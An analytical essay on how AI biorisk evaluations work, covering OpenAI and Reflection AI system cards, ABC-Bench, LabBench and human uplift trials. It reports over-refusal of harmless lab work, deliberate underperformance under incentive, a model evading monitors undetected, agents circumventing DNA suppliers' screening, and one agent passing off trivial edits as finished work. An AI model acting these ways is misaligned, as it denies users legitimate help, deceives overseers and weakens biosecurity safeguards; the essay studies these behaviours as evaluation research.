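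However, written answers don't always keep a test difficult for models. OpenAI's long-form biorisk questions also require written answers, and they cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. By February 2025, OpenAI considered this test close to saturation, although versions of the model without safety training had passed a mark of only 20% on every stage. OpenAI seems to have meant that the test could no longer provide reassurance, since models could now put together relevant information about each stage. ProtocolQA may have stayed harder because it requires finding a particular mistake, while the long-form questions reward gathering and explaining information.

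Even GPT-4o beat the human average of 40% on SecureBio's virology questions when models had to choose one answer. OpenAI later switched to the stricter version, which requires models to select every correct statement, and all the models in the GPT-5.4 comparison still beat the typical expert.

### Changes between one card and the next

A test result can look more or less reassuring depending on which expert score OpenAI compares it with. For the tacit-knowledge quiz, OpenAI first used the experts' median score (57%), then their 80th percentile (63%), and later emphasised their consensus score (80%). For the written version of ProtocolQA, the consensus score it reported fell from 57% to 54% between December 2024 and February 2025, although OpenAI described the same group of 19 scientists. In its comments on GPT-5.4, OpenAI compared the ProtocolQA results only with the consensus score, though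 a model could score below that and still outperform most of the experts.

A model with web access may find the answers to a published test online, which inflates its score. In April 2025, a version of o3 with web access and no safety training scored 43% on the written ProtocolQA, compared with 42% for the median expert, a lead of about one question out of 108. By July, OpenAI had searched more thoroughly for leaked answers and lowered o3's score to below the expert median.

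Score gains from web access can also reflect real ability, because an attacker could search too. The tacit-knowledge questions are not online, but browsing still raised deep research's score on them by 4 points and o3's by 7. Some of this supposedly unwritten knowledge must therefore be on the web, or be easier to work out with its help. OpenAI's 2026 name for the quiz, "Biorisk knowledge", is more accurate.

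The published margins of error are too narrow for some uses. OpenAI calculates them from how much a model's score varies when the model answers the same questions repeatedly. As the company acknowledges, this leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. For a score of 28% on 108 questions, that uncertainty alone gives a margin of about eight points either way.

Refusals are the main problem with the GPT-5.4 results. OpenAI reported the tacit-knowledge score both with refusals counted as wrong and with refusals counted as right. A model that refuses 10% of the questions and gets 78% of the others right would score 70.2% if refusals count as wrong, 80.2% if they count as right, and 78% if they are excluded. Only the 80.2% figure is above the expert consensus of 80%. Counting refusals as right is sensible for ruling out danger because it gives the highest score the model could have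 achieved, but it can't show that GPT-5.4 knows more than the experts' consensus.

### High capability and ASL-3

By early 2025, OpenAI's tests could no longer rule out with much confidence that its models could help novices. In February, OpenAI wrote that several of the tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It repeated this for o3 in April, when it first used a revised version of its Preparedness Framework, but rated o3 below High.

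In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make weapons. Some ASL-3 protections make the model harder to steal, and others block its use for weapons.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July for ChatGPT agent, which can do web research, operate a browser and run code. Under the revised framework, a model has High capability if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but it treated the model as High and turned on the safeguards for that level.

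The scores had changed little. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on the virology questions and remained below the expert consensus on the tacit-knowledge quiz. It scored highest of the models on the written ProtocolQA, but still below the median expert. OpenAI argued that several small improvements could together take a model past the threshold.

SecureBio's outside tests did find a fairly specific improvement. Its staff chose ten questions from World-Class Biology that required a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. This selection favours the newer model, but SecureBio chose 15 hard questions from the Virology Capabilities Test in the same way, and the agent failed those just as o3 had. The agent seems to be better than o3 at finding information, but not much better at laboratory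 judgement.

Seven biosecurity experts who each used the model for three to five hours also had mixed views. They rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10 and expected it to help graduate students and experienced researchers most. But it got details wrong, and they thought some of these errors could lead a user with some experience to waste months of work and thousands of dollars.

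The standard of proof had changed more than the test results. In September 2024, OpenAI treated the lack of proof that o1-preview could help novices as a reason for the lower rating. In July 2025, it gave ChatGPT agent the higher rating without such proof. The second approach makes more sense when the potential harm is very large and the tests are weak. Its drawback is that the rating does little to distinguish later models. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and a specialised biology model are all rated High, although their abilities differ.

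The High rating also covers chemistry, for which there is even less evidence. OpenAI prioritises biology tests because a biological attack could be more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for both fields. All four tests it lists for GPT-5.4 are about biology.

### Newer tests and GPT-Rosalind-5.5

OpenAI's newer troubleshooting test, TroubleshootingBench, avoids some of ProtocolQA's problems. It covers 52 of scientists' own unpublished procedures, with three questions on each that models answer in writing. Scientists had to significantly change several steps in any procedure they had taken from a publication. Twelve other experts with PhDs took the test, and OpenAI uses their 80th percentile score of 36.4% as a rough threshold. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 scored only slightly above earlier models.

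OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) offers a limited check on whether tests with fixed answers and tests with written answers rank models in the same order. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training in the life sciences, available only to approved organisations. It scored at least as high as GPT-5.5 on five of six tests, including the tacit-knowledge quiz, the written ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. It scored lower on the virology test, which has fixed answers.

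The two formats therefore mostly agreed, and the one disagreement was between two tests with fixed answers. That disagreement was probably due to subject matter, because OpenAI had not specifically trained the model on virology. The evidence is fairly weak, since "at least as high" includes ties and one model is a modified version of the other.

OpenAI also compared GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses about ten times as much computation per answer. GPT-5.5 Pro did better on virology and on creating biological threats, as OpenAI had expected. On those subjects, longer reasoning by a general model helped more than extra training in other areas of biology. But the specialised model scored 63.2%, against 55.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5, on Labwork Bench, a private test about how changes to real laboratory protocols affect results.

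Two of the six tests cover biological design and have thresholds that don't depend on an expert's score. In one, the model must pick the one working protein from five similar candidates. OpenAI proposes treating 50% correct as concerning, because errors compound across the steps of a project. In the other, the model competes with free software at designing DNA sequences. OpenAI set the threshold at an 80% win rate, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 fell well short. Although this result covers only one narrow skill, it is a better basis for ruling out danger than most quiz results, because a model that does worse than a free program adds little for someone who can use that program.

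### Who writes and marks the tests

When questions are kept secret so that models can't learn the answers, outsiders can't check those answers for errors. On the tacit-knowledge quiz, even the experts' consensus answers match the key only 80% of the time, and some of the mismatches may be errors in the key. Righetti pointed out that one review had found only 43% of the virology questions in MMLU to be free of errors.

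Language models mark many of the written answers. OpenAI used o1-preview to mark answers to the long-form biorisk questions, including o1-preview's own, after checking its marks against those of one biosecurity expert. Reflection AI used a panel of three models to mark several of its tests, and versions of all three were also among the 13 models it compared. A model may give higher marks to answers that resemble its own. Neither arrangement is necessarily unfair, but it would be useful to have human experts check a random sample of each model's answers by marking them too.

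In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns readers not to compare new scores directly with those in earlier cards, because its graders, data and policies change. The warning is about tests of how models respond to harmful requests, but the revision of o3's ProtocolQA score shows that it also applies to biology tests. The safest comparisons are between models that OpenAI tested together for the same card.

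A low score is also less reassuring if a model can fail on purpose. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, found that GPT-5.4's accuracy on a set of questions fell by six percentage points when the model had an incentive to do badly. Apollo found no deliberate underperformance unless it gave the model an explicit goal that called for it. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when the company pushed it to evade its monitors. Evaluators who want to rule out a danger therefore increasingly have to show that the model was trying, although these experiments don't show that either model held back on biology tests.

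Developers also choose which tests to run, what scores should cause concern and whether to release the model. Outside testers help, but they depend on the access the developer gives them. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the product apparently changed and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of searching at length. Its scores on two of the tests then fell below o3's, which reflects the product's settings that day more than the model's ability.

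### How Reflection AI rated Beam

Reflection AI's report on Beam combines four kinds of evidence and reaches a much less worrying conclusion than OpenAI did about ChatGPT agent. Reflection AI rated the model "Limited" for biological weapons, meaning that Beam does not materially increase the threat compared with similar models that people can already download.

The knowledge test results are the most concerning. Beam beat the expert reference scores on all four of SecureBio's tests, by 15 to 31 percentage points. Reflection AI focused more on comparing Beam with 12 other open models, among which it ranked sometimes near the top and sometimes in the middle.

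Beam was weaker on two agentic tasks, ranking eleventh on both. In the first, designing DNA fragments for assembly, it succeeded in 82% of attempts. The second tested whether a model could get around the safety checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Beam averaged 27.9% on this task. When Reflection AI counted only the best of three attempts at each sequence, Beam's average rose to 51.6% and its rank to fifth. The higher figure may be more relevant to a persistent attacker, if the attacker could tell which attempt was best.

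Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, the second-highest rate among the models compared, and answered 97.2% of harmless ones.

The human evidence came from 20 people without a background in science or engineering, none with more than an undergraduate education. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open model. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historic pandemic virus, but did no laboratory work. An expert scored the plans against 14 requirements.

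The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI treated these results as slight evidence that Beam was safer and concluded that neither model offered novices material uplift.

The second conclusion is too strong for a trial of this size. If one of ten participants scores above zero, the true proportion could be as high as about 45%. The trial also had no group that used only the internet, so it measured the difference between two models rather than the uplift from either. The person who scored 56 is hard to dismiss as an outlier, because one capable novice could be enough to cause harm. The trial can't show whether that person's score was due to Kimi K3 or to unusual ability.

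Reflection AI relied on much less evidence for chemical weapons. Its only published knowledge test was WMDP's chemistry section. It also cited an outside assessment, and again rated the risk as Limited.

Beam came within about four points of GPT-5.5 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but the two models are rated differently because their developers use different criteria. OpenAI, which treats GPT-5.5 as High, considers whether a model might be able to help a novice. Reflection AI considers whether a model adds to what people can already download.

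OpenAI's argument about small improvements adding up also counts against Reflection AI's approach. If every developer compares its new model only with the latest ones available, each release could count as Limited even as open models became far more dangerous over several years. Reflection AI can reply that withholding Beam would do little good while Kimi K3 and similar models remain available. That is a reasonable argument for releasing Beam, but it isn't evidence that models of this kind can't help a novice.

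## Long tasks carried out by AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a search engine, a programming environment and specialist software. A program called a harness passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results, which the model uses to select its next step. This cycle may repeat dozens of times before the model submits a finished product, such as a working script.

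A quiz question usually states the relevant facts and requires only one answer. An agent on a long task has to find the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, choose a tool, notice when a step has failed and judge when the job is done.

### Programming a laboratory robot

One of the three tasks in SecureBio's ABC-Bench is to program a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA with a commercial kit. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) class this task as harmless in itself.

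The agent starts with the kit's manual and a description of the robot and the liquids in its plastic plate. It uses the lengths and concentrations of the DNA to work out how much of each liquid to use. It then writes a script that loads the right equipment, moves the liquids and keeps the mixture at the right temperature for the right time. It can run the script in a simulator and correct any errors. Finally, it submits the script in an exact format, and a grading program gives partial credit for each requirement the script meets.

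A knowledge test could check whether a model can give the right temperature or calculate a volume. It would probably miss the error in a script that gets both right but uses a plate name the robot doesn't recognise.

Errors of that kind were common when Liu and colleagues used a real robot. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the scripts using the manual and webcam photographs. A person told it where the liquids were and passed on any error messages, but didn't fix the code. The model typically corrected each mistake after seeing the error message once, and all three attempts produced the right DNA. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 30%, and the kit is standard.

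The model still did better with the real robot than in the simulator. Liu and colleagues think this is because the model didn't always check its work when left alone in the simulator, whereas with the robot a person kept returning errors until the script ran. An agent's score when working alone may therefore understate what it can do with an attentive helper, even one who adds no expertise.

### ABC-Bench and the experts

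The other two tasks are designing DNA fragments for assembly and getting around suppliers' safety checks. Liu and colleagues ran eight models ten times on each task. The table leaves out the safety-check task, and its scores exclude attempts that a model refused.

| Model | Fragment design | Fragment attempts refused | Robot script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 58% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 0% | 51% |
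| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 28% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5 | 76% | 0% | 57% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 1% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 71% | 52% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Average expert | 33% | – | 20% |

On the safety-check task, three models refused every attempt and Claude Opus 4 refused 90%. The best score among the other models was 78%, compared with 22% for the average expert. Liu and colleagues point out that models did best on tasks with published instructions and worst on this one, which has no published method.

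Every model beat the median expert on every task for which it had a usable score. The experts were biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience and at least two years of programming in Python. They had up to five hours per task and earned $200 for each. Only nine experts completed the robot task. Biologists would normally design fragments with a dedicated website or by hand, but here they had to write code, and some of their mistakes were programming errors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that having to code may have held the experts back, although the experts' instructions contained more hints than the models' did. The results are therefore good evidence that agents can do these jobs through code, but weaker evidence that they are better biologists than the experts.

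### Agents using biological design tools

*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, also from SecureBio, tests whether agents can use specialist AI tools to redesign a protein, a workflow that could serve medicine or be misused. Its nine tasks include writing a plan, finding data, choosing software and picking the best designs. The paper reported results for six models in 2025, three of which refused every task. The others could often find information and identify suitable tools, but they were inconsistent at planning and at applying biological knowledge when they ran the tools.

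When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on ABLE in April 2026, the model did about as well as other leading models on the attempts it didn't refuse, but it refused so many that SecureBio could conclude little. In some refusals, the model declined, offered a safer alternative and then produced work that met some of the original requirements. On one task, every attempt contained a refusal, but the average score was still above zero.

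Such partial refusals make a single score hard to interpret, because it depends heavily on how refusals are counted. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts and refuses at some point in eight of them. It still scores 50% in four of those eight and zero in the other four. In the two attempts without a refusal, it scores 90%. Its average is 38% if all the work counts, 18% if refusals count as zero, and 90% if attempts with refusals are excluded.

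RAND studied the same kind of work with newer models. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) first tested seven models' knowledge of which tool suits which job, and let them search the web. On questions that described only a function, such as designing a protein, six of the seven scored above 80% when choosing from a list of 53 tools. On questions that described a particular goal with some potential for harm, many scores were between about 30% and 70%. Refusals explain only part of the drop, because models that answered nearly everything also did worse. However, the two sets contained different questions, so the second may have been harder.

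Lee and colleagues then had agents operate two of the tools, one that predicts which changes to a virus would help it escape immunity and one that designs new proteins. The agents had to navigate each tool's code, supply the right data and run it. Most of the agents that agreed to try could do this, but not every time.

The failures were often small. In one harmless version of the task, agents redesigned a protein that glows green. GPT-5.5 sometimes submitted designs that didn't begin with methionine, the building block that normally starts a protein, although this is a textbook fact and the omission was visible in its output. Claude Opus 4.7 overlooked gaps in a data file and submitted proteins of the wrong length. Grok 4.3 often abandoned the tool because it assumed the tool needed a graphics processor, despite instructions to the contrary.

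Lee and colleagues think that a diligent user could have prevented many of these failures by asking follow-up questions, even without knowing the tools. They didn't test whether any of the proteins would work, so the study measures whether agents can operate the software but provides little evidence about the quality of the agents' designs.

### Research tasks with real data

Other tests cover ordinary research, mostly in drug development. LifeSciBench has 750 tasks written by 173 scientists with industry experience. More than half of the tasks include material such as figures, tables or DNA sequences. The model writes one free-form answer to each task, so LifeSciBench falls between a quiz and a fully agentic test. An answer passes if it earns at least 70% of the credit on a marking scheme that averages 25 points.

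OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) reports pass rates of 36.1% for GPT-Rosalind, the company's specialised life-science model, and 25.7% for GPT-5.5. GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of text-only tasks but 28.1% of those with files or web links. It did worst on tasks with numerical answers, passing 14.8%. OpenAI suggests that strict marking may explain some of the low score, since a small slip can make an exact answer wrong.

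Many failed answers were still partly useful. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the credit but passed less than a fifth of the time, often because it missed a constraint or didn't turn its reasoning into a usable decision. A specialist could perhaps repair such an answer, but someone who had to rely on it might not notice that anything was missing.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, in which agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. Many older tests use charts and images that scientists selected for publication. OpenAI argues that such tests may miss the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations of everyday work.

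### Knowledge that agents don't use

LabBench, from the company Gamow Labs, tests whether agents can decide what to do next. (It is unrelated to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench.) Each of its 20 tasks gives the agent the records a real laboratory had when it made a decision, but hides what the laboratory concluded and did. The agent must commit to a next step, which markers compare with the laboratory's decision using 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria.

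*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five agents once on each task. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did about equally well, meeting 40.8% and 40.5% of the criteria, followed by Grok 4.7 with 29.6%. Each score has a margin of error of about seven points. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task, compared with 35 for Claude Opus 5.5.

The agents were better at interpreting past experiments than at choosing new ones. They met 47% of the criteria about identifying what something was, but only 21% of those about choosing, ranking or committing to an option. None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

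Reilly and colleagues then took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong. To each task they added one sentence that pointed GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had but did not give the answer. The model then got all five decisions right. In one task, four of the five agents had designed the right experiment to find out whether an early reaction in dying cells was causing the deaths, but had ranked it second. The added sentence was "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander." GPT-6 Astra's score on that task rose from 20% to 75%. On another task, the model corrected its decision, but its score rose only from 35% to 40%.

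This is the most direct evidence in these studies of a gap between having knowledge and applying it. It also suggests that a knowledge test might miss the gap because a well-written question, much like the hint, directs the model to the consideration that matters. GPT-6 Astra would probably choose correctly if a quiz asked which of two experiments could separate a cause from a side effect, but in the full task it had to identify that question itself.

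Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably recall it. That is plausible, though a good hint may also supply some of the judgement the models lack. Knowing which consideration should decide between two experiments is a large part of being a good experimenter. The people who wrote the hints also knew the answers, and a beginner wouldn't know which hint to add.

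The hint experiment ran each hinted task only once, and its five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate of about half. Since a model's answers vary between runs, some decisions might have changed without a hint. Repeating each task several times with the hint, with an irrelevant sentence and with neither would take little effort and would settle whether the hints made the difference.

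Lee and colleagues found that giving agents more information doesn't always help. To imitate users with more knowledge of biology, they gave agents increasingly detailed instructions. Stating the correct length of the glowing protein removed a common error. But on a virus protein, agents did worse as the instructions grew more detailed, possibly because the details distracted them from a database they needed. The LabBench hints worked because each addressed a known mistake, but even a knowledgeable user may find it hard to predict which mistake an agent will make.

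LabBench may also understate agents' abilities. Gamow Labs reworked tasks that a model solved too easily, which lowers scores, and an agent can lose marks for a sensible plan that differs from the laboratory's. The company sells tasks of this kind, so it benefits from showing that models need them.

Agents have done better when they could learn from results. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reported that GPT-5 made a standard procedure for copying DNA 79 times as efficient. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the same model worked with a robotic laboratory through repeated rounds of experiments and cut the cost of making proteins by 40%. Both projects had a single number to improve, which makes it much easier to tell whether the last step helped. LabBench tests a single decision and provides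 no feedback.

### Whether static and agentic tests rank models alike

The clearest comparison between static and agentic scores covers only three models. On the static Virology Capabilities Test, GPT-5.5 scored highest. Both it and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat every expert, but GPT-5.4 did not. On the agentic ABC-Bench, GPT-5.5 at least matched GPT-5.4 on all three tasks but set no new best scores. It could not have set one on the robot task, because Gemini 3.1 Pro already had a perfect score.

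Both kinds of test therefore put GPT-5.4 below Gemini 3.1 Pro and no higher than GPT-5.5. Their only possible disagreement is over whether Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 is better. This is weak evidence either way, because two unrelated tests would put three models in the same order one time in six. GPT-5.5 also lost some marks on ABC-Bench through slips that have little to do with biology, such as wrong indentation in a script.

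Larger comparisons have other problems. Beam's rank fell sharply from SecureBio's pathogen test to the design of DNA fragments, but the leading scores on the pathogen test were almost equal. Lee and colleagues gave the same seven models a quiz and practical tasks, but the quiz scores were mostly too close together to rank the models, and two of the strongest models refused most of the practical work with viruses.

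Agentic tasks don't all rank models in the same order either. In the ABC-Bench results, Claude Sonnet 4 was second of eight models at designing fragments and last at programming the robot. The rank correlation between the two tasks is about −0.35, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. With only eight models, three of which refused at least half the fragment attempts, that figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Still, a mismatch between a quiz and one agentic task doesn't by itself show that the quiz is the worse measure, since two agentic tasks from the same benchmark can differ just as much.

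### Agentic tests reach their ceiling too

Agentic tests can become saturated as quickly as quizzes. In *Announcing BixBench* (March 2025), Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues introduced a test of bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer. Agents work with biological datasets, and markers check whether their conclusions match those of scientists. Mirror Physics' *Benchmarking Scientific Intelligence* reports that the company's agent scored 92% on BixBench-Verified-50, a checked selection of 50 questions from the test, with only four wrong answers.

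Other tests of data analysis show similar progress. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) has ten tasks in which agents run a complete analysis and produce the final files. Leading agents mostly succeed without a custom harness. Agents have already achieved perfect scores on two of the three ABC-Bench tasks.

Length and complexity still make a large difference to how well agents perform. According to *BixBench3* (Koch, 2026), most existing tests contain analyses that would take a person about an hour. *BixBench3* covers whole research studies, in which the scientist sets the goal and general plan and the agent must build a working analysis from the raw data. On average, an attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, 0.48 out of 1.

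A similar pattern appeared in simulated experiments. *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab* had six models design experiments on 137 simulated biological systems and work out how each system behaved. More capable models did better, but all six did significantly worse as the systems became more complex.

Whether a test uses agents is therefore a poor guide to how long it will remain informative. The robot task and BixBench give agents clear goals and often let them check their own work. LabBench instead leaves agents to decide what matters, and no agent meets even half of its criteria.

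### Harnesses, refusals and signs of a test

An agentic score measures a model and its harness together. LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology* found that the harness affects how a model searches, writes code and recovers from mistakes, and that simpler harnesses with fewer tools often made work faster and cheaper. A harness can also change what a model refuses. In Lee and colleagues' study, all the refusals on the harmless glowing protein came from Claude Opus 4.7 in one commercial harness. In LabBench, each model ran in its own company's harness, which reflects how customers use the models but means that differences in scores can't be attributed to the models alone.

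Small tool errors can also distort comparisons with people. Liu and colleagues corrected simple mistakes in the experts' scripts, such as wrong indentation, before grading them. If a grading program penalizes an agent for the same mistakes, the agent's measured lead over the experts understates its lead in biology.

Refusals affect agentic tasks more than most quizzes because a refusal at any step can end the whole task. Models also refuse harmless work. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a small test that asked models to research and report on how a common laboratory method removes human cells from medical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, while the older Claude Opus 5 and all the open models completed the report.

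It is better to report refusals and ability separately. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* pairs the two in one benchmark, partly because refusals disrupt legitimate research. Switching off a developer's content filters isn't enough to separate them, because GPT-5.5 itself still declined many of SecureBio's tasks.

Models may also behave differently if they recognise that they are taking a test. A long task gives them more clues that it is a test, such as artificial files or a simulator in place of a real machine. Liu and colleagues worded their task about safety checks to hide its purpose, but several models from OpenAI and Anthropic recognised the potential for misuse and refused. The refusals show that models can infer what a task is for, but not that these models knew they were being tested.

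The way evaluators describe a task can also change how hard a model tries. To save computing time, Lee and colleagues told agents that the protein design task was only a demonstration. Grok 4.3 wrongly concluded that its computer couldn't run the tool, so it made simple edits to the protein sequence and called them a demonstration. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the mistake about the hardware, but the task's wording may have made a substitute seem acceptable. They used automated scanners to look for patterns in the agents' records. Evaluators could use the same method to find runs in which agents remark on being tested, and compare their scores with those from other runs.

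ABC-Bench has only three tasks, each with up to ten variations, and LabBench has 20 tasks. Ten runs show how consistently a model programs one robot, but not whether it could program a different machine or adapt if a reagent ran out.

### What low research scores say about harm

Low scores on drug-discovery tasks do little to rule out danger, because many of those tasks are probably harder than the dangerous ones. A model that can't choose the best next experiment in a drug programme might still guide someone through a known procedure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, argues in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that an agent can lower barriers without advancing science, by helping people use capabilities that already exist. The ABC-Bench results fit this concern, because agents were strongest where published instructions were available.

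But known procedures also go wrong, and someone then has to decide what to change. In one LabBench task, the laboratory was choosing conditions for cutting DNA into pieces of a useful size. All five agents looked at the highest point on a graph and ignored a broad shoulder that showed much of the DNA was still uncut. Anyone following established instructions might have to make a similar routine judgement, so this failure is more relevant to practical harm than failing to choose a promising drug target.

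Evaluators could therefore report separate results for tasks that involve carrying out and fixing established methods. In LabBench, 60 of the 406 criteria concern developing laboratory tests, and BioBasicsBench covers only routine work. Low scores on such tasks would be more reassuring than a low overall score on LifeSciBench, if the model was trying and had suitable tools. Even then, a person working with the agent might catch errors that the agent would miss on its own.

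These tests cover chemistry much less than biology. LabBench has 40 criteria on improving early drug candidates, and some LifeSciBench tasks include files of chemical structures. ABC-Bench, ABLE and the RAND study all concern biology. None of the five measures whether an agent can complete an established chemical procedure.

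## Trials with people working at a computer

Unlike agentic tests, trials at a computer include the person who uses the model. Researchers give two groups the same written or programming task, one group with a model and the other with only the internet, and compare the results. Anthropic argues that a quiz can't replace such trials.

Few companies run them. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers and listed a trial only for Anthropic.

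### Novices on eight sets of tasks

Zhang and colleagues, mainly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, ran the trial with the widest range of tasks. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology answered questions from six tests over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python, did the longer tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work either with or without models, and most did a single task.

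People in the model condition could use o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models in any combination, plus a Google tool that writes research reports. They sent about a third of their messages to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study, and only 11% of participants used it. The control group could search the web but had to avoid AI features such as search summaries.

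The models multiplied the odds of a correct answer, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one, by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half. With a starting accuracy of 5%, the interval corresponds to a final accuracy between about 12% and 27%. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as four times the accuracy, but the fourfold increase is in the odds.

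The table shows average scores on tasks of different formats and lengths.

| Task | Format | Time limit | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), 60 questions | Select every correct statement | 1.5 hours per question | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, 40 questions | Select every correct statement | 1.5 hours per question | 10.4% | 41.3% |
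| ABC-Bench, designing DNA fragments | Agentic | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| ABC-Bench, getting around suppliers' safety checks | Agentic | 5 hours | 0% | 0% |
| Long virology design task, in six parts | Agentic | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% |

People with models also did better on LAB-Bench's multiple-choice questions, on two sets of short-answer questions, and on programming a laboratory robot. The long virology task was the only one of the eight sets without a gain.

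The gain from using models was 23 and 31 percentage points on the two multiple-choice tests, 61 points on one five-hour task and zero on another, so it didn't shrink steadily as tasks got longer. According to Scale AI's own summary, the largest gaps came on longer tasks, with the long virology task as an exception. On most task sets, scores with models kept rising as people worked, while scores without them barely changed.

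The results are less certain for longer tasks, because each was a single problem that about 15 people attempted. The scores for fragment design are consistent with seven successes among nine people with models and one among six without. If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. The zeros on the safety-check task may only mean that the task was too hard for both groups.

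### The long virology task

Before starting the long virology task, participants in both groups had two hours to read a published paper describing the method the task depends on. They therefore didn't have to find the right source, which is much of what a model could have done for them. One person in the control group said a model seemed less necessary here than on tasks that involved a lot of information.

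Zhang and colleagues think the paper given to participants explains why access to a model showed no gain. This is plausible, because models working alone did not receive the paper and consistently found suitable literature themselves. But the groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm, and the control group did better on three of the six parts. Repeating the task without the paper would test this explanation. If it is right, a model may add little to a written design when someone already has a clear publication to follow.

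Comparing people with models is even harder on this task. The researchers accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions, which affected three of the ten marking criteria for the final part. Two of the four models that attempted the task alone refused most or all of it, and the researchers scored refusals as zero.

### Models that did better than their users

On most tests with scores for both, the best model working alone outscored novices who had help from models. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the best model scored 49.2% and assisted novices scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Assisted novices would have almost doubled their score on the molecular biology test by copying the best model's answers.

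This comparison is slightly unfair to the novices, since nobody could have told them beforehand which model would do best. But they also seem to have trusted the models too little, since people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Most tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. One found that Claude and Gemini disagreed about whether plain water would do in a particular step, and sensibly concluded that relying on a single answer was risky.

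Participants were also overconfident in their answers. When they said they were 100% confident, those with models scored about 45% on average, and the control group scored about 35%.

There were two apparent exceptions. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, assisted novices scored 41.3% and the average model scored 41.1%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially useful on such open-ended questions. A simpler explanation is that some participants found the Humanity's Last Exam questions posted online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early. The test also had only 18 questions, with one participant for each.

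A model's test score therefore usually overstates what a novice achieves with it. Assisted novices scored about half as high as the best model on molecular biology and about 70% as high on LAB-Bench, so an evaluator can't estimate a person's result by reducing the model's score by a fixed percentage.

### Objections to the study

*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with AI help, points out that even the assisted novices got most answers wrong, but the marking was strict and specialists also scored low. Assisted novices beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert baseline, including VCT, where the experts scored 22.2%. The experts did better than the novices in molecular biology, where they scored 32.5%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half, so the study doesn't establish that a novice with a chatbot is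 as capable as a virologist.

The post also argues, too strongly, that the long virology task was the only one with real potential for misuse. The pathogen test covers work with organisms that biosecurity experts chose for their possible use in weapons, and another task involved getting around safety checks. The argument is stronger against the study's finding that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, because many of the questions concerned ordinary laboratory work, which safeguards should allow.

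The small groups are a more serious weakness. All the results on the six question sets come from the same ten people, and some participants had experience in testing or prompting language models. Everyone also knew whether they had a model, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge could have biased the results. They say no placebo exists for a chatbot, and argue that most of the people answering the written questions had little reason to cheat because they earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers. But that flat wage also gave the control group little reason to persist, which could exaggerate the benefit of the models.

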